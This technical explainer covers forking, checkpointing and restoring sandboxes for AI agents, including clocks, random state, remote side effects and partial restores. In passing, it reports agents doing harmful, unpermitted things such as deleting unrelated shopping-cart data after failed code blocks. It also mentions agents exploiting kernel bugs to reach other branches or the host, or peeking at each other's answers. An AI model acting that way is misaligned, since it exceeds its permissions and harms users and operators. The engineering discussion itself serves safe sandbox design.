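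### What `fork()` copies

Suppose the web server in the example uses 200 MiB of memory, or 51,200 pages, and calls `fork()` after turn ten:

1. The kernel creates a record for a new process, the child, and gives it a new process ID, say 4390.
2. It copies the server's page tables, which list where each page is in physical memory. At 8 bytes per page, that comes to about 400 KiB.
3. It makes the server's writable pages read-only for both processes. Both now read the counter from the same physical page.
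4. When the child handles a request and tries to change its counter from 7 to 8, the processor interrupts it. The kernel copies that one page and lets the child write to the copy. The original server's counter is still 7.

According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the call's only overhead is copying the page tables and creating the new record. The interruptions in step 4 come later, one for each shared page that either process changes.

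Using `fork()` to create a branch causes several problems. The child has a new process ID, so `kill 4127` still stops the original server. The child also loses its timers. Its open files share a single position with the parent's, so if the child reads 100 bytes of a log file, the parent's next read skips those 100 bytes. `fork()` doesn't copy the disk, so both servers write to the same `app.db`. It also copies only the process that calls it, so the shell isn't copied. These problems don't matter much when a program calls `fork()` just to start another program, as is usually the case.

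### Why a forked server can hang

Many web servers use several threads, and `fork()` copies only the thread that calls it. Suppose thread A accepts connections and thread B updates the request counter. Before changing the counter, a thread takes a lock, which is a value in memory that makes other threads wait. If A calls `fork()` while B holds the lock, the lock is marked as taken in the child's memory, but the child has no thread B to release it. The child then waits forever the next time it tries to count a request.

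The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *fork(3p)* describes this problem and allows the child of a multithreaded program to call only a short list of safe functions until it starts another program. Even ordinary memory allocation isn't on the list. The bug is hard to catch in testing because the child hangs only if some thread held a lock at the time of the fork.

The POSIX committee considered and rejected a second call, `forkall()`, that would copy every thread. If a thread is waiting for data from a network connection when the program calls `forkall()`, that thread and its copy then both read from the same connection, and each may get part of the message. A fork of a whole sandbox therefore has to copy all the threads and give each copy of the sandbox its own connections and open files.

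### DeltaCR's frozen templates

DeltaCR, the part of DeltaBox that saves processes, still uses `fork()` but ensures that the agent's process has only one thread when it forks. Libraries that call a language model usually keep connections and background threads inside the agent's process, so Dong and colleagues moved these into a separate process, the network proxy. The agent exchanges short messages with the proxy through named pipes and never opens its own network connection to the model.

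DeltaBox makes its checkpoints between actions, while the agent is waiting for the model. After turn ten it works like this:

1. The agent's process finishes its last command, stops any temporary threads and passes its next request to the proxy.
2. It calls `fork()`. DeltaCR freezes the child, which becomes the template for turn ten, and the original process continues.
3. DeltaFS freezes the current file layer, so the files match the template's memory.
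4. CRIU writes a dump to a file in the background. The proxy meanwhile holds on to the model's response if it arrives early.

DeltaBox registers the checkpoint as its last step. If something fails halfway, a search can't later select the incomplete checkpoint.

To restore turn ten, DeltaBox kills the current agent process, switches the file layers and forks the template. The new child continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, but doesn't get its next command until the files are in place. The template stays frozen, so DeltaBox can fork it again for another branch.

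This fast path wouldn't help the developer in the running example. If other threads or child processes are alive at the checkpoint, DeltaBox restores from the CRIU dump, which includes the whole process tree, instead of from a template. The web server is such a child process if the agent's process started it. The counter would still come back at 7, but more slowly. OpenAI's Codex has the same problem because its agent loop uses several threads and starts other programs, and DeltaBox's adapter for Codex relies on CRIU. Templates work best for the kind of agent that Dong and colleagues tested in their code-repair searches, a single-threaded Python process that has loaded a lot of data and runs short commands.

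### Many branches, many templates

DeltaCR's `fork_n` operation can start three branches from turn ten by waking the template once, forking all three children and then freezing it again. Starting them one at a time would mean waking and freezing the template three times. Beforehand, DeltaBox prepares a separate OverlayFS mount for each child, with the frozen layers below and an empty writable directory on top, so each child can start immediately with its own view of the repository. Reinforcement learning benefits most, because it often starts dozens of attempts from the same state. Dong and colleagues tested `fork_n` with up to 64 children.

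A tree search has the opposite need, with few children per checkpoint but many checkpoints. Each template keeps the old version of every page that the agent has changed since, so the templates gradually fill the sandbox's memory. DeltaBox has a few ways to limit this:

- It can cap the number of templates and discard the one that has gone unused the longest. A restore to that checkpoint then uses the CRIU dump.
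- It can skip the template and the dump after commands that only read, such as `cat` and `grep`. To return to such a point, it restores the last full checkpoint and runs the reading commands again. A command counts as read-only if every part of it is on a fixed list and none of its output goes to a file.
- It can delete checkpoints that the search will never select again, but it keeps any CRIU dump that a later incremental dump still needs.

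DeltaBox can also copy a new child's pages in the background so that the child's first writes don't have to wait. This eliminates most of the page sharing, and the option is off by default.

### TClone and whole desktop sessions

A desktop session is a poor fit for templates because it consists of many processes that talk to each other. With the Chrome browser open, a session from the OSWorld benchmark runs about 40, according to Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *BunshinRL*. TClone, an earlier system from the same group, copies all of them into a new container next to the original. BunshinRL uses a later version of the mechanism, called BunshinFork, to train agents. After turn ten, a fork goes roughly like this:

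1. The system briefly freezes every process in the container. Like CRIU, it records their threads, registers, open files and parent-child relationships.
2. During the same pause, it takes a Btrfs snapshot of the files and copies the page tables. The original can then continue.
3. It creates a container with its own process list, network and mounts, and rebuilds the processes there with the same IDs as before.
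4. CRIU would now load each process's saved memory. Instead, a kernel module connects each new process to the pages of its counterpart in the original container and makes them read-only. From then on, Linux copies pages on the first write, as it does after `fork()`.

The copied web server keeps all its threads. Thread B still holds the lock, so it can finish its update and release it. In each branch, the server has the ID 4127 inside its container, and the shell has `DEBUG=1`. With TClone's option `--copies=3`, the harness gets three branches from a single freeze.

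Connections between programs inside the container survive as well. The system closes connections to the outside, because a remote server can't distinguish the two branches, and both might send the same request. A client on another machine would have to reconnect. The program that draws the desktop runs inside the container, so each branch gets its own windows, cursor and clipboard. Some memory isn't shared. Notably, each branch gets a private copy of the display buffers.

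Avoiding duplicate file data in memory takes extra work. Linux caches recently read data separately for each file, and it treats a file and its copy in a Btrfs snapshot as different files. The same library can therefore take up memory twice even though the disk stores it once. TClone comes with a modified Linux kernel that lets these files share cached data. BunshinFork gives each branch a private OverlayFS layer on top of one read-only snapshot, so all the branches read the same underlying files and the ordinary Linux cache avoids the duplication.

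Low-overhead forks also let a system run a tool call before the model requests it. In BunshinRL, a small classifier predicts the next call from those recorded in earlier training rounds, and the system runs it in a fork while the model is still generating its response. If the model then requests exactly that call, the run continues in the fork. Otherwise, the system discards the fork and runs the actual call from the earlier state. For example, if the system wrongly predicts that the model will run the test suite, discarding the fork removes everything the tests wrote to disk, but not a ticket that a test created in the issue tracker. Huang and colleagues therefore propose restricting network access for these forks.

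BunshinRL also keeps snapshots from earlier runs of the same task. If a new run starts with the same tool calls and arguments, it can skip them and fork from the matching snapshot. To save memory, BunshinRL keeps live snapshots for only some of the turns. To reach any other turn, it forks the nearest earlier snapshot and replays the calls in between.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

TClone needs root access because Linux keeps its records of processes and memory inside the kernel, where ordinary programs can't change them. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, keeps a second set of these records outside the host's kernel. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a program called the Sentry receives every system call from the sandbox and does the work a kernel would normally do. If the web server requests its process ID, the Sentry returns 4127 from its own table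 without calling Linux. The server doesn't appear in the host's process list. The Sentry also has its own code for memory, files, networking and signals, and programs in the sandbox can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks.

gVisor has its own checkpoints, but they do go to disk. As gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore* explains, the command `runsc checkpoint` saves the Sentry's records and the sandbox's memory to files, and `runsc restore` loads them into a new container. By default the original container stops. With `--leave-running`, gVisor restores it immediately, so it may come back with a different process ID on the host. A restored program can start before all its memory has loaded, as with CRIU's lazy restore, and gVisor first checks that the machine has every processor feature that the old one had enabled.

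gVisor treats the time between checkpoint and restore much as a laptop treats sleep. Suppose the harness restores the server after an hour. An ordinary 30-second timeout that had 10 seconds left still has at least 10 seconds, but the time of day has moved forward by an hour, and an alarm set for a time within that hour goes off at once.

A program can also find out whether it is the original or a restored copy by opening `/proc/gvisor/checkpoint` before the checkpoint and reading it. The read returns `resume` in the original and `restore` in a copy. The web server could use this to decide when to reseed its random-number generator.

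### TimeTravelContainer

NVIDIA's TimeTravelContainer adds a live fork to gVisor. In gVisor, one ordinary program already has in its memory all the records that TClone has to extract from Linux, so it can copy them. It gives the new branch its own processes, threads, open files and network stack, and marks the original's memory pages as copy-on-write. Guo and colleagues report that the time a fork takes depends mostly on copying the records and hardly on how much memory the programs use.

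The first time a branch writes to a file, TimeTravelContainer makes a private copy, using a reflink if the host's filesystem supports it and otherwise copying the whole file. Unlike DeltaFS, it covers every file in the container, so the package in `/usr/local/lib` branches along with the repository.

Branches spend much of their time waiting, either for the model or because the search has moved to another part of the tree. Guo and colleagues describe two ways to free an idle branch's resources. Pausing a branch stops its threads but keeps its memory, so it can continue immediately. Dehydrating a branch also moves its private pages to disk.

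Suppose three branches share a 2 GB server and each has changed 100 MB. Dehydrating one of them writes about 100 MB and frees the same amount. The shared pages stay in memory because the other two branches still use them. When the harness wakes the dehydrated branch, the branch starts running at once, loads its private pages as it needs them, and refers to the shared pages again. Its private memory returns to about 100 MB, rather than the full 2 GB it would occupy after a CRIU restore.

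A fork can also start on another machine. The new branch begins with empty memory and fetches the contents as it needs them, 1 MiB at a time, from the original machine or shared storage. This helps when a search outgrows one machine, but a branch that soon uses most of its memory must fetch most of it over the network.

### Privileges and crashes

The systems differ considerably in what the machine's owner has to allow:

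| | DeltaBox | TClone | TimeTravelContainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a live fork copies | One process with one thread | All processes in a container | All processes in a container |
| Memory that branches share | Unchanged pages, if they start from a template | Unchanged program memory and cached files, but not display buffers | Unchanged pages |
| Files that branch | The task's repository | The container's filesystem | The container's filesystem |
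| What the host must allow | Virtual machines | Root access, kernel modules, Btrfs, and a modified kernel for sharing cached files | An ordinary user account |
| Process memory left after a host crash | CRIU dumps that have reached the disk | None by default | Only the private pages of dehydrated branches |

DeltaBox needs a changed kernel in the guest, where DeltaFS runs as a kernel module, but the version that Dong and colleagues presented in November 2026 needs no changes to the host's kernel. Guo and colleagues class DeltaBox with the systems that need a changed kernel, without this distinction. TClone has the most demanding requirements. Huang and colleagues' installation guide has the user build modified versions of CRIU and three container tools, and the software runs only on x86-64 machines.

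TimeTravelContainer is the only one of the three that suits a shared computing cluster where users have no root access. It also runs on Macs with Apple processors, and on Windows through Microsoft's Linux subsystem. gVisor normally needs root to set up a sandbox's network, and its developers recommend rootless mode for sandboxes without a network. Guo and colleagues say that their version needs no root and copies the network state inside the container. But an agent that installs packages also has to reach the package index outside, so that connection is worth testing before a team relies on TimeTravelContainer.

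A live fork doesn't survive a host crash, because the branches exist only in memory. DeltaBox's background dumps protect against this, though the host may crash before the latest dump reaches the disk. TClone saves no memory to disk by default. With `--persistent`, it writes the original's memory to disk after the branches have started, and with `--persistent=sync` it finishes writing before the command returns. To get a consistent copy while the original keeps running, TClone calls `fork()` on each process and saves the children. The children lack some of the original's threads, but this doesn't matter because they never have to run.

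TimeTravelContainer saves a dehydrated branch to a file on disk, but the file contains only the pages that the branch doesn't share with live branches. If the host crashes, the shared pages are lost and the file is of little use. A long run that must survive a crash therefore needs complete checkpoints as well as forks.

### When branches share a kernel

Branches that start from a Firecracker snapshot each have their own kernel. Live forks share a kernel, which saves memory but isolates the branches less well.

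DeltaBox (Dong et al.) runs all the branches of a task in one virtual machine. Each branch has its own process and its own writable layer for the repository, but all branches share the guest kernel and the network proxy. This keeps edits to source files separate but may not isolate servers. If two branches each start a server on port 8000, the second may fail to start because the port is taken. An agent that runs `pkill python` to stop its own server may also stop servers in other branches. A researcher could easily mistake either failure for a result of the agent's choices.

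TClone's branches have separate process lists and networks, which prevents both accidents. They still share the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel bug could reach the other branches and the host. In *BunshinRL*, Huang and colleagues consider containers sufficient for their web and desktop tasks and recommend virtual machines for tasks that need special privileges, such as running containers inside the sandbox. The sample command in their TClone guide further weakens isolation by turning off two of Linux's usual container protections, the system call filter and AppArmor's access rules. That may be acceptable for a benchmark on a dedicated machine, but it is a bad idea for unreviewed code.

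gVisor puts another layer between the agent and the host. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the Linux kernel, which have no code in common. In TimeTravelContainer, though, all the branches of one container depend on the same gVisor program and the same pool of pages. A bug there could let one branch read another's memory, and if the program crashes, it probably takes every branch with it. gVisor advises running different customers' programs in different sandboxes, and the same caution makes sense for agents that compete with each other or might look for each other's answers.

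Shared memory can also reveal information through timing. For example, a write to a shared page takes longer than a write to a private one. gVisor's *Resource Model* acknowledges that sharing host memory between sandboxes leaves room for such side channels, and gVisor's *Security Model* leaves the defence against hardware side channels to the host. An agent repairing a web application is unlikely to exploit this, but the timing difference matters in a task that measures speed, because a new branch is slower at first, while it makes its private copies.

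Harnesses can combine the two kinds of separation by giving each task its own virtual machine and forking the branches inside it. This puts a separate kernel between the agent and both the host and other tasks, but only the fork mechanism separates branches of the same task. DeltaBox already works this way, and gVisor's default mode also runs inside a virtual machine.

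## What can no snapshot of a sandbox restore?

Every method so far, from a Git commit to a live fork, changes only what the sandbox contains. The ticket in the running example is in a remote issue tracker, so no saved disk or memory page includes it.

Suppose an agent has created ticket 42 in a tracker outside the sandbox by turn ten, and the developer starts two branches from that turn. In branch A, the agent repairs the application, describes the repair in a comment and closes the ticket. When the agent in branch B looks up the ticket a minute later, it finds the ticket closed and the solution in the comment. Restoring branch B to turn ten doesn't reopen the ticket. If the harness restores a turn from before the ticket existed, the agent will probably create a second one.

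A restore can also erase the sandbox's record of what the agent did outside it. If the agent opened a ticket and saved its number in a notes file, restoring a snapshot taken before the note was written removes the note but leaves the ticket. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that outside effects must remain traceable to the records that authorised them. The harness should therefore log remote calls somewhere that a restore doesn't touch.

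### Open network connections

A TCP connection consists of two records, one in the kernel at each end. Each end numbers the bytes it sends so that the other can put them in order and notice gaps. The connection works after a restore only if the sandbox's record matches the remote one, which the harness can't change.

CRIU can rebuild the sandbox's record using a Linux feature called repair mode, in which changes to a connection's record send no packets. According to CRIU's *TCP connection*, it works roughly like this:

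1. During the dump, CRIU blocks incoming packets for the connection. Otherwise a packet could arrive when the process no longer exists, and the kernel would reply with a reset, which closes the connection at the other end.
2. CRIU saves the sequence numbers, any data waiting to be sent or read, and the options that the two ends agreed on when they connected.
3. To restore the connection, CRIU creates a new socket in repair mode and sets its address and sequence numbers. It then calls `connect`, which in this mode marks the connection as established without contacting the other end.
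4. It puts the waiting data back, leaves repair mode and lets packets through again.

The only effect on the remote end is a delay. The restored process must keep its IP address, so if it is restored on another machine, the address has to move with it.

CRIU can stop a process and later continue its open TCP connection because the connection carries no data in between. A rollback breaks the connection if data has moved since the snapshot. Suppose a web server in the sandbox had received 5,000 bytes from a remote database by the end of turn ten and 9,000 by the end of turn eleven. After a rollback to turn ten, the restored server needs byte 5,001, but the database will continue with byte 9,001. Two branches can't both continue the connection either, because they would use the same address, port and sequence numbers.

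For branching, the harness can use CRIU's `--tcp-close` option, which restores connected sockets in a closed state. The server then has to open a new connection and restart any unfinished database transaction, because a database normally rolls back such a transaction when the connection closes.

After a virtual machine resumes, the guest kernel still lists all its connections as open. Connections between programs inside the guest continue normally, but Firecracker doesn't guarantee that connections to the outside survive. The guest may detect a dead connection only when it sends something and gets a reset or no reply. AWS advises developers to have their programs check connections after starting from a snapshot, and says its own client libraries usually reconnect automatically.

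Dong and colleagues' network proxy for DeltaBox also avoids this problem for the agent's connection to the language model. DeltaBox doesn't roll back the proxy, so its record of the connection still matches the remote end's. But a proxy can't take back requests it has already sent. All branches share whatever the proxy stores, such as a login, so it should store as little as possible.

### Clocks after a restore

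Linux programs mostly use two kinds of clock. The wall clock gives the date and time. A monotonic clock counts up from an arbitrary starting point and never goes backwards, which makes it suitable for timeouts.

A process that CRIU restores reads the correct time from the host's wall clock, but the monotonic clock needs an adjustment. If CRIU restores the process on a machine that booted more recently, the monotonic clock could show a lower value than before, and a program measuring elapsed time might get a negative result. Linux prevents this with time namespaces, which give each container its own offset for the monotonic clock. CRIU has supported them since version 3.14, according to CRIU's *Time namespace*. The kernel's developers left out the wall clock because of the complexity and overhead, as the Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)* explains, so the harness can't use a time namespace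 to give a branch the date and time of turn ten.

A virtual machine can have the opposite problem, a wall clock that is behind. *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes this problem in Firecracker guests at Prisma, which hosts applications. The guest calculates the wall clock by adding an offset to its monotonic clock. If both resume from their saved values after an hour, the wall clock is an hour behind. Ordinary drift is much smaller. In a virtual machine that Orlenko kept awake for six hours, the clock drifted at a rate of about one second every three days.

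Correcting the wall clock can make timeouts expire early. On some hosts, Firecracker used to move the guest's monotonic clock forward by the time since the snapshot. If the server had 20 seconds left to wait for a client and the harness restored it an hour later, the timeout expired at once. Firecracker fixed this bug in version 1.15.1, but users can turn the old behaviour back on with the `clock_realtime` setting, which also updates the wall clock. A program inside the guest can instead correct only the wall clock. Prisma's start-up program does this for machines that stay running for a long time, reading the host's time through a virtual clock device. A harness could do the same after each restore.

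Correcting the guest's clock doesn't make an expired login token valid again, because the issue tracker checks the token against its own clock. If a website has renewed its security certificate since the snapshot, a guest whose clock is still behind will reject the new certificate as not yet valid. Some services also refuse signed requests whose timestamps are more than a few minutes off. The harness should therefore set the clock, then get new tokens, and then run the agent's next command.

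### Random numbers and identifiers

Programs often use random numbers to create unique identifiers. A common kind is the UUID, a 128-bit value that is usually random and long enough that two programs are extremely unlikely to pick the same one. This assumes that the programs' random-number generators are in different states. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that clones of a virtual machine are too alike to meet this assumption.

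Suppose the server creates record numbers with Python's `random` module, which keeps its state in the server's memory. The developer starts three branches from turn ten, and each server receives a request. Because the branches start with the same random state, all three servers give their new record the same number. This is harmless while each branch has its own `app.db`. If the branches write to one remote database, the second branch's record either causes an error or overwrites the first branch's record. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) warns that duplicated state can also lead two clones to create the same secret key.

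The virtual machine generation ID, or VMGenID, lets a guest detect that it may be a copy. It is a random 128-bit number that the host places in memory the guest can read. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the number changes when the host restores a snapshot or clones the machine. It stays the same when the machine pauses, reboots or moves to another host without interruption, because there is still only one copy. The host also notifies the guest kernel of the change, and since version 5.18 Linux has responded by reseeding its random-number generator.

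This protects programs that get every random number from the kernel. AWS lists Python's `secrets.SystemRandom` and Node.js's `crypto.randomBytes` among the functions that do this. It doesn't protect programs with their own random number generators, such as the server in the example. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* says that there is no general solution for such generators and recommends not using them before a snapshot. AWS offers a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that is safe to use with snapshots.

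AWS takes its image snapshots before the agent starts work, so a program can follow this advice by waiting until its new machine is running before it creates anything unique. The advice is harder to follow for a snapshot taken at turn ten, when the agent's programs have already been running for a while and the agent may have written some of them without considering snapshots.

Reseeding also has no effect on identifiers that already exist. Linux creates a random boot ID each time it starts, and all clones of a snapshot have the same one. If the server registered with a remote job queue under a random name before the snapshot, every clone has that name, and the queue may treat them all as one worker. A newer virtual device, VMClock, has a counter that changes under the same conditions as the VMGenID. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* suggests that guests respond to a change by replacing identifiers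 and resetting connections, but someone still has to write the code to do this for each program.

When CRIU restores a process or DeltaBox forks one, the virtual machine around it keeps running, so the machine's generation ID doesn't change. The kernel's random number generator isn't rolled back, so programs that use it get new numbers. But a program with its own generator repeats its old sequence and gets no warning. The harness can restart such programs or send them a signal to reseed, if they support it. Whether branches should draw different numbers depends on what the researcher wants to compare.

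### Simulated services

There are several ways to keep branches from interfering with each other through a remote service:

| Approach | Does each branch get its own version? | What happens to the real service? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated service in the sandbox | Yes | Nothing |
| Database that can branch | Yes | The original data stays as it was |
| Delayed requests | Partly, while the requests wait | It changes once the harness sends them |
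| Compensating actions | No | It changes, and later requests undo the changes |

The simplest solution is to put a copy of the service inside the sandbox. If the issue tracker runs there and stores its tickets on the sandbox's disk, an ordinary snapshot includes ticket 42, and closing it in branch A has no effect on branch B. The AppWorld benchmark takes a similar approach. Its agents write code to operate simulated applications, including a shop and a mail service, that keep their data in databases.

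This let Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, rerun 200 recorded AppWorld episodes in which a block of code had failed halfway. All 200 reruns reproduced the original run. Their own database snapshots, however, were incomplete. At first the snapshots skipped large tables, so they missed changes to the shopping cart, and even the final version covered the mail, file and payment applications only partly. A simulated service is therefore easy to restore only if the snapshot includes all its data.

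*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks each restored environment before the model acts by comparing recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes of the state with their expected values. It also simulates the user, who responds to what the agent does in the new branch. Replaying the recorded replies would be wrong because they answered different messages.

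Simulations suit benchmarks and training. They are less useful to a developer whose agent must work with a real tracker, which may have limits and errors that the simulation leaves out.

### Databases that can branch

If the remote data is in a database that the developer controls, the database itself may be able to branch. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, compare several designs, all based on copy-on-write:

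- Neon, a version of PostgreSQL, marks a position in the write-ahead log. The new branch shares all pages with its parent up to that position and stores only its own later changes.
- Xata runs unmodified PostgreSQL on storage that shares disk blocks between branches.
- Dolt stores tables as a tree of small pieces and identifies each piece by a hash of its contents. Versions share identical pieces, and users can compare and merge them as in Git.

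In tests by Ang and colleagues, Neon ran ordinary queries at nearly full speed but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's branch operations were almost instant, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

Tree search needs both operations to be fast. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that in a search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before it reached its limit on simultaneous branches, while DoltgreSQL, Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version, completed 17% within the two-hour time limit. Tasks with few branches are more realistic. For example, an agent can find the one harmful transaction among 1,000 with about ten branches, by branching from a healthy state, replaying the first half of the log, running the tests, and repeating with whichever half contains the fault. *Supporting Our AI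 Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and made 50 times as many rollbacks.

The harness also has to match each database branch to a sandbox branch. Each restored web server still has the original database's address in memory, so all three servers will write to the same database unless a configuration change or a proxy redirects them.

### Delayed requests

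A harness can also hold back requests until the developer has chosen a branch. In the example, branch A's comment and its request to close ticket 42 would wait in a queue, so the ticket would still be open when branch B reads it. If the developer chooses branch A, the harness sends both requests. Otherwise it deletes them.

Delaying a request works well for a final step such as closing a ticket. It is awkward when the agent needs the service's reply to continue. For example, an agent may try to cite a new ticket's number in a commit message before the tracker has assigned one. The harness could supply a placeholder, but it would later have to find and replace it everywhere the agent used it. A delayed request can also fail when the harness sends it, for instance because someone else has deleted the ticket. This method offers no way to undo a request once the harness has sent it.

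### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new request that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as reopening a ticket that the agent closed. The agent could work out these requests itself, but Trofimov and Novikov found that after a block of code had failed with some of its changes already made, agents did something harmful that the task didn't allow in an estimated 24.6% of cases. Most often the agent repeated a change that had already succeeded, but in a few cases it deleted unrelated data, such as the contents of a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier. After a restore, a model may also issue a slightly different request for the same operation, which the service can treat as new.

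Planarian prepares the compensating actions automatically. The harness sends the agent's remote calls through a state proxy, which speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. The prototype by Guo and colleagues supports databases that use SQL, the standard database language. For each SQL statement that changes data, the proxy does the following:

1. It saves the current values of the rows that the statement will change or delete.
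2. It runs the agent's statement.
3. It records the keys of the affected rows, which identify any new ones.

All of this happens in one transaction, so the database never makes the change without also saving the information needed to undo it. The proxy then adds the compensating action to an undo log. It handles one request at a time, which keeps the log in the right order.

Suppose the tracker's tickets are in such a database and the agent makes three calls on turn eleven:

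| Call | What the proxy saves for the undo | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise ticket 42 from low to high priority | Old row: ticket 42, low | Set ticket 42 back to low |
| 2. Create ticket 43 | New key: 43 | Delete ticket 43 |
| 3. Delete ticket 42 | Old row: ticket 42, high | Put ticket 42 back with high priority |

The checkpoint after turn ten includes the proxy's position in the sequence of calls. To return there, Planarian stops the container and undoes everything after that position, starting with the last call. It puts ticket 42 back with high priority, deletes ticket 43, and then sets ticket 42 to low. If Planarian undid the calls in their original order, the last step would put ticket 42 back with high priority, which is wrong for turn ten. Once the database is back in its earlier state, Planarian restores the sandbox's files and processes.

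The proxy refuses any call it can't undo. This keeps rollbacks reliable but limits what the agent can do. The agent couldn't send an email through the proxy, for example, because no later request can unsend it. The harness must also stop the agent from reaching the service in another way, such as with `curl` in the shell, because those calls wouldn't be in the undo log.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague sets ticket 42 to medium priority after the agent's first call, undoing that call overwrites the colleague's change with the old value. Two branches would interfere with each other in the same way. Guo and colleagues therefore don't let a forked sandbox use the state proxy unless the service can create separate branches, as Neon and Dolt can. With an ordinary database, the developer can try several versions of turn eleven one after another,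 rolling back between them, but can't run them in parallel if they need remote access.

The method adds little time. Guo and colleagues replayed the recorded calls from 50 database tasks, took a snapshot after every call and rolled everything back at the end. Each database call took 1.3 times as long, but the total time rose by only 3% because the calls were short compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

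An undo doesn't always restore a database exactly. Many databases number new rows with a counter that doesn't go back when a row is deleted. In the example, the next ticket after the rollback would therefore be number 44, even though ticket 43 no longer exists. The rollback also can't recall any email the tracker sent the team when ticket 43 appeared.

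## What goes wrong when only part of the state is restored?

Rolling back the sandbox but not the issue tracker leaves the two inconsistent. The same can happen inside the sandbox, because its files and running programs depend on each other. If only some parts are restored, the sandbox combines state from different moments. Each part may be an exact copy, so checking the files or the memory separately doesn't reveal the mismatch.

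In the running example, the harness might return only some of the parts to turn ten:

| Back at turn ten | Still at turn eleven | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Server's memory | Files | The server loads part of the upgraded package |
| Files | Server's memory | The server lists a database row that no longer exists |
| Transcript | Sandbox | The model has no record of the upgrade |
| Sandbox | Transcript | The model assumes that the upgrade is still in place |

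### Old memory over new files, and new memory over old files

Python programs often load a module only when a function first needs it. Suppose the server had loaded half of the package's modules by the end of turn ten. The harness restores the server's memory, but the disk still holds the upgraded package. When a request needs another module, Python loads the new version alongside the old ones, a mixture that never existed in the original run. The server may crash because the new module calls a function that the old ones lack, or give wrong answers. An agent that sees the error will probably look for the cause in `app.py`.

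In the opposite case, the harness restores the files but leaves the newer processes running. Suppose turn eleven also added row 58 to `app.db`, and the restarted server read that row into memory. After the restore, the row is gone from the database, but the server still shows it to users. If a user edits the row, the server sends the database an update that matches no rows. SQL doesn't treat that as an error, so the edit is lost.

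The process that a partial restore misses is often part of the harness. Dong and colleagues point out that agent frameworks commonly run commands through a long-lived helper process inside the sandbox. If a rollback undoes only the file edits, the helper still has in memory file contents that are no longer on disk.

Databases can become inconsistent with programs in the same way. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments*, an agent inspects a database's structure from a Python session and then wants to try alternative designs. If the harness branches only the database, the Python session keeps its old information about tables and columns. If it branches only the Python session, database changes made in one branch show up in the others.

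An agent can also cause a mismatch by cleaning up after itself. Wu and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to start a virtual machine with QEMU and make its login prompt available on port 6665. The agent undid its own mistakes six times with shell commands, which took 17 of its 52 steps. One QEMU process survived repeated `kill -9` commands and kept the port occupied for the next attempt. The agent eventually solved the task.

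### When the transcript is out of step

If the harness restores the sandbox but keeps the whole transcript, the model still reads that the upgrade succeeded. It may then edit `app.py` for a package version that is no longer installed. Guo and colleagues use the term "context consistency" for agreement between what the model reads and the state of the environment.

The harness can cut the transcript back to turn ten, but the model then has no record of why turn eleven failed and may try the same upgrade again. Guo and colleagues' Planarian keeps the transcript. After a rollback, it gives the harness a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that state. The harness appends these to the model's input. DeltaBox instead resumes the agent process from the instruction after the checkpoint, with no record of the abandoned attempt, which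 suits a tree search that keeps its records elsewhere.

An outdated record of progress instead makes the agent repeat work it has already finished. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the file contains "abb" instead of "ab" after the agent repeats turn three. The damage depends on the command. Running `echo "a" > foo` twice in a row has the same result as running it once, because it overwrites the file, but `echo "b" >> foo` adds another letter each time. Repeating a database insert can also do damage, while reinstalling a package is usually harmless.

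Popular agent frameworks have this problem too. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks that save a workflow's progress so it can continue after an interruption. The tests made no model calls and counted how often each action with an outside effect ran. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat finished work after a planned pause, but it did after the operating system killed the process. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed methods when it restored a checkpoint, although its documentation says it doesn't. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeats some earlier code, but its documentation warns developers to make that code safe to repeat.

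Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In most tests, every process carried out the action that was waiting for approval. Simultaneous resumes could happen if a harness wrongly treats a running worker as crashed and starts a replacement. If the action creates a ticket, the tracker would then contain a duplicate.

### Saving and restoring the parts together

According to Dong and colleagues, a simple combination of OverlayFS and CRIU may capture the files and the memory at different moments, register an incomplete checkpoint, or resume a process before its files are in place.

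To capture everything at the same moment, the harness should save between turns, when no command is partway through. Planarian uses a lock to make each snapshot wait until all running commands and remote calls have finished, and to block new ones until the snapshot is complete. Crab recognises the end of a turn when the agent sends its next request to the model. It saves the sandbox while the model generates a response, and holds the response back if it arrives before the checkpoint is finished.

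Waiting for commands to finish isn't enough when a web server is running in the background. A client may send it a request between turns, and the server may then write to `app.db` after the harness has saved the server's memory but before it has saved the disk. Planarian prevents this by freezing the whole container. For processes that continue after a dump, CRIU's manual similarly recommends at least taking a filesystem snapshot from a script that CRIU runs when the dump is complete.

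A checkpoint can also fail halfway. Suppose the filesystem snapshot after turn ten succeeds, but the disk fills up during the memory dump. If the harness has already listed the checkpoint as usable, a later restore may combine turn-ten files with turn-nine memory. Planarian therefore marks a checkpoint as pending until every part has succeeded. Crab publishes a checkpoint only after saving the new data and matching it with the other parts. If anything goes wrong before then, Crab marks the checkpoint as failed and never offers it for a restore.

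A restore normally starts with the files, because CRIU opens them by path while it rebuilds the processes. Planarian therefore starts CRIU only after everything else has been restored. DeltaBox can restore files and memory at the same time, because its restored process gets no command until both are ready.

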